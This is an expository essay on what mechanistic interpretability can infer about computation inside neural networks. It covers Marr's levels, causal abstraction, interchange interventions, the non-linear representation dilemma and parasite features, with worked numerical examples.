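# What interpretability methods can and cannot infer about computation inside neural networks

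## Task, algorithm, network and chip: four ways to describe the same system

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Such networks translate text, recognise images, predict protein shapes and, as large language models, write prose and code. Engineers choose a network's general layout and the procedure that sets its constants, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output, and they usually do not know them. Interpretability is the field that tries to discover those steps. Its mechanistic branch studies the inside of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives that branch's aim as understanding the mechanisms well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such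 as controlling it.

A statement like "this network does addition" may be about the answers the network gives, the procedure that produces them, the numbers inside the network, or the electronics it runs on. Good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another, so it helps to separate them before looking at any evidence.

### What a network computes

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the result is

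a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give an activation of 4. The inputs 0 and 1 give −2, which the ReLU changes to 0.

A layer consists of many neurons, whose activations form a vector that is the input to the next layer. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. Each new input changes the activations but not the weights.

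Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a vector, which the layers then update by adding to it. Some of the updates come from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To update a token's vector, a head computes a "query" vector for that token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and each earlier one. It scores how well each key matches the query and converts the scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The average of the values, weighted by these fractions, determines what the head adds. Layers of ordinary neurons usually follow, and these work on each position separately. Finally, the network turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

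Anyone who has the weights can compute all of this exactly, and can stop the calculation at any point to change a number. Few sciences have this much access to what they study, but researchers still don't know what the numbers mean.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced a similar problem with the brain. Physiologists had learned a great deal about single nerve cells but, Marr thought, very little about what circuits of them were for. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) illustrates his remedy with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics of the transform is the same whether one computes it with digital memory, adders and multipliers, using a procedure called the fast Fourier transform, or with a laser and photographic plates, using an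 optical procedure.

Marr's *Vision* (1982) gave the scheme its standard form, with three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical form of those representations and steps. The name "computational" is confusing because "computation" ordinarily means the steps, so "task" is a plainer name for the top level.

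*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting to introduce the levels. Take the list 8, 3, 5, 1. Bubble sort goes through the list, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. The first pass produces 3, 5, 1, 8, the second 3, 1, 5, 8, and the third 1, 3, 5, 8. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. It turns 8, 3 and 5, 1 into 3, 8 and 1, 5, then merges these into the sorted list. A laptop or a clerk with index cards can carry out either procedure, which gives four systems that all perform the same task.

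You cannot tell which procedure sorted a list from the starting and finished lists alone, but seeing 3, 5, 1, 8 as an intermediate step can rule out merge sort. The number of comparisons also helps distinguish the procedures. Bubble sort needs 499,500 comparisons to sort a thousand names that start in reverse order, whereas merge sort never needs more than 9,000 for a list of that length.

Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it occurs twice over in the example. One task has many algorithms, and one algorithm has many physical forms. Chandaria and colleagues express it as a pair of many-to-one maps, from physical states to algorithmic states and from those to input–output functions. The maps run upwards only. If they are given, a complete physical description settles which algorithm is running, and the algorithm settles the task. In the other direction each description leaves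 a crowd of candidates below it. (It does not follow that any material whatever could do the job. Chandaria and colleagues keep that stronger claim, substrate independence, separate.)

Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called the levels "nearly independent". He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend Marr's scheme to interpretability researchers, put more emphasis on the constraints between levels: the task narrows the range of possible algorithms, and the machinery limits which algorithms can run. The two views are compatible, because a constraint from one level can rule out most of the candidates at another and still leave more than one.

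### When two procedures count as one algorithm

The upward maps are also difficult to define, because somebody has to decide which differences between procedures matter. Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, describes two programmers who each write a merge sort. Their programs differ in detail, but most people would say that they express the same algorithm. In this view, an algorithm is a class of programs, and the rule that sorts programs into classes determines which ones count as the same algorithm.

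Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 21 and 6. One version takes remainders: 21 divided by 6 leaves 3, and 6 divided by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is 3. The other version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a very simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to take a remainder is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ. Blass and colleagues also build chains of small edits that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, though no single edit clearly makes it a different algorithm.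 Yanofsky, whose earlier work they had criticised, accepts that the choice of rule is subjective and studies the whole range of possible rules, from counting every program as its own algorithm to counting all programs with the same outputs as one.

The problem occurs in networks small enough to write on one line. The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). It also equals ½(a + b) + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a). A network using the first formula starts from b and adds the amount by which a exceeds b, if any. A network using the second starts from the midpoint and adds half the distance between a and b. Given 7 and 3, the first computes 3 + 4 and the second computes 5 + 2. They give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but whether they run different algorithms depends on how finely one describes the steps. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm therefore needs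 a stated level of detail and a definition of "runs", for which there are formal proposals.

### Two meanings of "implementation"

Marr's lowest level, implementation, fits a brain or a cash register but is ambiguous for a neural network, which is itself an abstract object that needs a machine to run on. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the network's weights and units at this level, and He and colleagues likewise speak of a set of neurons there. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, include the network's architecture in the implementation in one case study, but in another they treat the implementation as the choice between an ordinary processor and one or more graphics processors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include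 both the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them.

Splitting the implementation level in two is cleaner. Marr's 1976 paper did this, putting mechanisms such as adders and memories one level above components such as transistors. For neural networks, the split gives four descriptions: task, algorithm, network and chip.

A very small transformer illustrates all four descriptions. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained models to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model receives the unsorted list and a separator, then outputs the sorted list one number at a time.

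| Description | What it specifies | In the list-sorting transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which output belongs to which input | The ten numbers in ascending order |
| Algorithm | The steps from input to output | Find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written, copy it, repeat |
| Network | Weights, activations and their layout | One layer with two attention heads and a vector of 96 numbers per token |
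| Chip | The physical device and its arithmetic | A graphics card made by Nvidia |

In the network, the query and key weights give a high score to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so most of the attention falls on the next number in order. The value and output weights then raise the probability of whichever number received the attention. This description is idealised, and the two heads can divide the work in more than one way. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were 4.7 apart on average, each head handled its own ranges of numbers. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same architecture on lists with an average gap of 2.2, one head copied numbers and the other came to suppress the copying. Both models sort, and if their steps are described coarsely, they share an algorithm but differ as networks. They run different algorithms if the suppression counts as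 a step.

Multiple realisation also holds between network and chip, because the same weights file can run on many devices. But chips round their arithmetic, so we have to measure whether the rounding ever affects the output.

The word "task" can mean the job that people intended the network to do or the input–output function that the network computes, and the two may differ. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment, published by McCoy and colleagues in 2024, in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. "Counting letters" is a poor description of the function GPT-4 computed, because it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This is presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

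### The training algorithm and the learned algorithm

Any trained network involves two algorithms. The training algorithm sets the weights, and the learned algorithm is the procedure the finished network carries out on an input. The training algorithm is usually a form of gradient descent, in which the computer runs the network on examples, measures the error of the outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. The engineers wrote the training algorithm and know it in full, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm. The sorting transformer was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, on 150,000 lists in batches of 512, and nothing in that procedure specifies looking for the next larger number.

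Writers who apply Marr's levels to machine learning sometimes describe the learning process and sometimes the trained network. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the deep Q-network, a system that learned to play Atari video games. They take its task to be choosing actions that maximise reward and its algorithm to be Q-learning, a method of improving estimates of future reward by trial. They place the neural network at the implementation level, together with the software settings. This is a sound analysis of how the system learns, but it does not explain how the trained network chooses its moves. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the same observation and apply the levels to the trained network instead, as interpretability research generally does. They warn that this is trivial without some interpretation of the internal numbers, because all one can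 say is that the activation vectors are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm.

Knowing the training algorithm narrows the range of possible learned algorithms, because training favours weights that give low error on the training examples. How much it narrows the range of internal procedures is an empirical question, but the two organisations of the sorting transformer suggest that small changes in the data can alter that procedure.

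### Why a complete record explains little

For any network and input x, we can give an exact account of how the network computes its output y by listing every multiplication, addition and activation along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network maps x to y, but they also call it trivial.

In the sorting transformer, for example, one pass over a full sequence takes close to a million multiplications, by a rough count from its published dimensions. A reader with a record of all of them would still not know that the model looks for the next larger number. The record also covers only one list, and it doesn't show which of its numbers would be different for another list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation compresses by using regularities to cover many cases in a short statement.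 Compression alone is not enough, as they note, because zipping a file does not make it easier to understand.

An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the network's, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs agree. Bubble sort is a behaviourally faithful account of a machine that runs merge sort, but a false account of how the machine works. A complete trace of the network's computation is perfectly faithful in the explanatory sense, because it consists of the network's own steps, so faithfulness cannot be the only measure of an explanation. A useful explanation leaves out some detail to be shorter and more general, and how much it can leave out depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more detail than a rough means of steering it.

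### The vocabulary of the evidence

To describe the computation more briefly than the trace does, researchers need units larger than single numbers. The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network is said to represent, such as "this text is in French". Sharkey and colleagues report that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so individual neurons seldom serve well as features. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations.

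Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, and each has its own experimental tool. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations. A probe on its own shows a correlation, and it can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. Second, the network must use the information. Researchers test this by removing the information and checking whether performance suffers, most commonly through ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average. Third, it must be possible for the network to get the property wrong. Researchers test this with patching, also called interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different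 input. For example, if activations from a French sentence are patched into the pass for an English one and the network continues in French, the patch has made the network get the language wrong in a predictable way.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it more strictly, as the smallest such subset. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the research into two phases, first locating the circuit responsible for a behaviour and then working out what algorithm it carries out. In terms of the four descriptions, the circuit's location is a fact about the network, and its interpretation is a claim about the algorithm.

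Suppose that a team has done both and announces that a network runs algorithm A. Four questions then arise.

A network runs algorithm A only if the steps of A correspond to something in its activations, and changing those activations has the effects that A predicts. Correct outputs do not establish this, as the sorting example showed.

A different algorithm might pass the same tests as A, or the network might run another procedure alongside A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises well contains one ideal explanation, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Their argument gives some reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but much less reason to expect that only one description fits that structure. The difficulty with Euclid's method suggests that more than one may fit.

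The lists in the sorting experiment never contained the same number twice. The algorithm "find the smallest number larger than the last one written" sorts such lists correctly, but on 5, 3, 5 it would write 3, then 5, and then find no larger number, leaving out the second 5. The algorithm therefore solves the task only for the kind of list the model was trained on, and we cannot infer from it what the network does with a repeated number.

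The hope that findings from one network hold in others, called the universality hypothesis, is a large part of the case for studying small models. Urdshals and Urdshals offer it some support, because the sorting transformer has heads that suppress copying, and similar heads had already been found in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. However, these heads make GPT-2 less confident in its predictions, while they make the sorting transformer more confident.

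## When a network counts as running an algorithm: definitions and theorems

When we say that a system runs bubble sort rather than merge sort, we match the steps of bubble sort to states of the system. Around 1990, two philosophers argued that anyone can find such a match in almost any object.

### The stone that sorts a list

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an idealised machine that moves through a limited set of states by fixed rules. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that so many molecules move inside a wall that some pattern in their movements must have the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they are right, we learn almost nothing about an object from hearing that it performs a computation.

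Bubble sort puts the list 8, 3, 5, 1 in order in three passes, which gives four lists including the original. A stone warming in the sun passes through 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. If we match each temperature to one of the four lists in order, the stone goes through the states of bubble sort, and a different matching would take it through the states of merge sort.

But we wrote the table after the event, and it covers only what happened, so it doesn't show how the stone would have sorted 2, 9, 4, 7. Also, no part of the stone holds the first number in the list, so we can't change that number and watch the later steps change. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers based a reply on these gaps. In his account, the state of a computation has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components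 do, even in situations that never arise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take up this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and ask what has to match. Their answer relies on causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when one model of causes and effects is a simplified version of another.

### Translating and intervening

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, while an algorithm's are quantities such as "the smallest number left in the list". We run a model by setting its inputs and applying the rules in order. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and applying the other rules as usual.

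Next we need a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show how to build one from three simple operations:

- Ignore some of the neurons.
- Gather the others into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, with no neuron in two groups.
- Sort the possible activations of each group into classes, one for each value of the variable.

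Call this translation τ. If i is an intervention that fixes the activations of one or more groups, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

for every such i. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm under it. Both routes must lead to the same values. The condition also covers the case of no intervention, so the two models must agree in ordinary operation.

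Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the objects are four binary numbers, x₁ to x₄, the obvious algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂, which is 1 if x₃ = x₄ and 0 otherwise. Its output C is 1, for "yes", if B₁ = B₂.

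Their network for this task has two layers of four neurons and one output neuron. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. On binary inputs, p is 0 if the first pair is alike and 1 if it is unlike, and q does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its activation is

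y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair is alike and 0 otherwise. The minus signs are essential because with weights of +0.99, two unlike pairs would give 1.98, the same kind of answer as one like and one unlike pair.

For the translation, we ignore the second layer. The values of h₁ and h₂ stand for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal, and the values of h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂, which is 1 if those two are equal. The output y stands for C, which is 1 if y is 0. We can now carry out an interchange intervention with base input 1, 1, 0, 0 and source input 1, 0, 1, 0. We run the network on the base but give h₁ and h₂ the values they have on the source.

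| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | p, q | y | Network's output | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |

The output changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts. Both unpatched runs give "yes", so the patch can't have just copied the source's answer. It changed an intermediate step, and the rest of the network used the new value.

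A rival algorithm could compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then check whether those two comparisons agree. On binary inputs both algorithms output "yes" exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both set the whole first layer to 0, even though x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. We can therefore rule the rival out, because no neuron in that layer or later can store the result of comparing x₁ with x₃.

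The network runs the original algorithm on binary inputs but not on all numbers. On the input 1, 0, 200, 0, the numbers in each pair differ, so the answer should be "yes". But p is 1 and q is 200, so y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

### Variables spread over many neurons

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed their network so that each variable had its own neurons. Training seldom produces this separation, and one variable is often spread over many neurons.

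Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a small case, a network that outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Neither neuron corresponds to x₁. If we take y₁ from a run on (0, 1) and patch it into a run on (1, 1), the two neurons' state corresponds to inputs of about (0.12, 0.68), which the network never receives. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before patching, x₁ and x₂ become separate coordinates, and we can swap either one without changing the other. We then rotate the result forward and run the rest of the network.

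The function that re-describes a layer's activations in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be invertible so that we can return to the network's own activations after the swap. In a network trained on the two-pairs task, Geiger and other colleagues could not find groups of neurons that stood for B₁ and B₂, but after rotating the layer's activations they found groups of coordinates that did.

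They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which learns an alignment map by gradient descent. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates for each variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the method runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both sets of activations, and replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's. It then rotates the modified activations back and completes the run. It makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. If they differ, it adjusts the rotation to bring them closer, leaving the network's weights unchanged. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs.

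The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on fresh test pairs after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The strict definition of causal abstraction is all or nothing, so IIA measures how close a network comes to meeting it. The search compares only final outputs, without labels for which activations should mean "alike". Researchers have generally taken a high IIA as sufficient evidence that the network contains the variable.

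### What happens if any map is allowed

Researchers usually restrict the search to rotations or other linear maps because they suspect that networks store information linearly, as directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows without it. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

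- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could arrange them in a numbered list. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that leads the rest of the network to give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
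- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild for a large language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct if they compute with unlimited precision. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task does not keep all inputs distinct, so we could rule out the rival algorithm there under any map.

The proof constructs an alignment map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, a layer takes on only countably many different activation vectors, while there are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore give each vector new coordinates so that any single coordinate identifies the vector. The coordinate assigned to a variable B then determines the value of B, since it determines everything about the run so far. A spare coordinate records the other variables.

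An interchange intervention mixes one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. If no ordinary run produces a mixture, we are still free to choose which activations the map sends it to. The mixture determines what the algorithm would output after the swap, so we map it to activations that make the network give this output. Such activations exist by assumption, and there are uncountably many of them, so we can choose different ones for every mixture and keep the map invertible.

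In this construction the alignment map computes the algorithm's answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and respond when we set its activations. The map has the same role as the table of temperatures, but the construction also meets the requirements that the stone failed, which were to have separate parts and respond correctly to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

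A proof that an alignment map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps of increasing power, from selections of single neurons through linear maps to reversible neural networks. They first applied them to small networks, sixteen neurons wide, that had learned the two-pairs task. With non-linear maps, the IIA for the obvious algorithm was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the two comparisons are easy to locate early in the network and harder to separate later.

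The non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But they did not work for one algorithm that the theorem allows, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. Further tests suggested that the first input was still present in the activations and that the trained maps were too small to use it.

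The larger experiments used indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the milk to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task after training. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched the untrained models of every size.

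They also tracked the 410-million-parameter model during training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout, including before the first step. Smaller non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

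The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. They can still score perfectly because IIA measures outputs after a swap, and the map can make every swap produce the right answer. Without swaps, the untrained models disagree with the algorithm, so they fail the full definition of causal abstraction despite an IIA of 100%. Researchers who report an IIA should also report the network's unpatched accuracy, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues do.

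The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding how powerful the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables may be. A linear map may miss a variable that the network uses but stores in a non-linear form. A sufficiently powerful map will find the variable whether or not the network uses it, and there is no agreed rule for how much power is too much. Researchers who use probes have had the same argument about probe complexity and haven't settled it either.

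### Linear maps and parasite features

One possible solution is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't work as a lookup table, so the construction in the proof no longer works. The Pythia results also suggest that linear maps follow what a model has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards this reading but admit that they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that some of the answer comes from the maps rather than the model.

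The restriction would be a problem if networks often stored variables non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols did this, recording each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though they mention features that need several dimensions. On this evidence, linearity is a reasonable working assumption for language models.

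But a linear map can still produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a map can combine two unrelated directions in a network so that they look like one variable. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output. Neither direction need influence the other in normal operation.

Their main example is deliberately absurd. In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb, so we say both "the man is" and "the woman is". Suppose one coordinate of a layer records gender, with −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and no later part of the network uses it. A second coordinate controls the verb. The network writes "is" when this second coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive, and both sentences set it to −1. The sentence about the man is therefore at (−2, −1) and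 the one about the woman is at (2, −1).

An alignment map can rotate these coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate runs along the diagonal between them. If we swap in the diagonal coordinate from the woman's sentence, the man's sentence moves from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The verb coordinate is now positive, so the network writes "are". The opposite swap moves the woman's sentence to (0, −3), and the network still writes "is". For swaps between these two sentences, the results exactly match those of an algorithm that uses plural verbs for women. The network contains no such rule, and without a swap it writes "is" in both cases.

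Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever a layer has both directions and the clusters of inputs are tight enough compared with the distance between them. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They also looked for parasites in real models, using a slightly more flexible map that follows a rotation with a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Plain rotations had some effect on the verb but did not consistently make its number match the subject's gender.

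The other main example is a claim that researchers might well have believed. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries a one if the ones digits come to more than 9. If the model has a variable for the carry and we patch its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the patches worked with the slightly more flexible map.

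Two checks count against the conclusion that the map found a carry variable that Llama uses. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also use the presence of a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, even though such shifts have nothing to do with carrying. Llama may still have a carry variable in some other form, but these patches do not reveal it.

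Another warning sign is a mismatch between where prompts lie in the two-dimensional plane that the map found and where the output changes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved test prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For both parasites, the two kinds of prompt were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement ("the key is", "the keys are"), each kind of prompt already lay in the region that produced its own output. A researcher who finds a high IIA can make the same plot to check for this mismatch.

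### The dispute over dormant pathways

Sutter, Yao and colleagues relate their finding to an argument that began two or three years earlier. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had shown that a patch could change a network's output through a dormant pathway, a direction in the activations that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when activated. The patch combined this pathway with a second direction that distinguished the inputs but had no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues called the result an interpretability illusion because the patch relied on the second direction.

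Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a patch isn't necessarily misleading just because it includes a direction that has no effect on the next layer. Suppose a network represents a feature along the diagonal of two coordinates and the next layer reads only one of them. Half of the feature's direction then has no effect on that layer, but a patch along the diagonal still changes a feature that the network uses. Atticus Geiger was an author on both sides of the exchange.

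The reply is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem of parasites. The model may use a parasite's separating direction for another purpose, and the parasite's steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The objection to parasites is that these two directions are causally unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard Makelov's illusions as a special case of this.

It is harder to define "causally unrelated" inside a network where nearly everything connects to everything else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which they think is usually enough. The first is that the directions concern properties that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions do not interact in the model's computation, so moving along one does not shift the point at which the other changes the output. The first condition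 relies on what we already know about English, and we may not have comparable knowledge for a less familiar task.

### Testing a claim by what it predicts

Another reply to the theorem is to require that an alignment map work on inputs it was not trained on. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their own construction as a form of extreme overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network and the algorithm. In an experiment on indirect object identification, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the IIA was low. A map that captures a real variable for "the giver is the second person named" should work for any names.

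This test is useful, but it rules out less when the new inputs are similar to the old ones. The maps that gave untrained models high scores also did so on held-out examples, as long as these were of the same kind as the training examples. The parasite for gender and number also worked on held-out sentences, and there is no reason for it to fail on new nouns, because the model marks their gender too.

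Geiger, Harding and Icard separate the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether saying so explains anything, which the discussion so far has treated as one. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map exists, however complicated. Such a map gives control over the network, because it translates any change to the algorithm's variables into a change to the activations that has the right effect. But they hold that some true claims of implementation explain nothing.

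A small circuit of theirs shows the gap. The variable D₁ records whether x₁ = x₂, but nothing depends on it. D₂ computes the answer to the two-pairs task from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. Even so, if we keep D₁ as B₁ and define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", we get exactly the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. The translation loses no information and respects interventions, but some interventions are strange. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with "x₃ equals x₄". Many people would say this circuit does not make the second comparison as a separate step.

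They think that intuition is about explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as understand the behaviour we have already observed. An algorithm helps with this if the system also uses it to handle new cases. Suppose a child has solved the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child judges whether the items in each pair are the same and then compares the two judgements. The child should then also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we were wrong about what the child had learned.

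Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a similar result for language models. In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and the unfamiliar versions used a different currency. The models tended to answer correctly when they processed the new input with the algorithm the researchers had already found.

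In both cases above, the match looked excellent within the set of swaps, but testing a simple prediction outside that set reveals the problem. If an untrained Pythia model ran the algorithm for indirect objects, it would complete the sentence with the right name, and it doesn't. Removing the carry feature from Llama should have damaged the model's addition if the model used that feature to add, but it didn't.

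Another problem with judging algorithms by prediction is that the one that predicts best may not match the network best. Suppose a network treats one particular unlike pair as alike and otherwise follows the two-comparison algorithm. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network exactly. But we may prefer the simpler algorithm, because it lets us describe the exception as an error and may be more useful on new inputs. Strictly speaking, the network does not implement the simpler algorithm, but that algorithm may still be the better explanation, depending on what we want to predict.

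### When two interpretations are the same

Even a well-tested alignment does not settle how finely to describe an algorithm's steps, the question that made it hard to say whether two versions of Euclid's method were one algorithm or two. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines an interpretation as an algorithm at a stated level of detail, and its implementations as all the networks that match it under a stated class of alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

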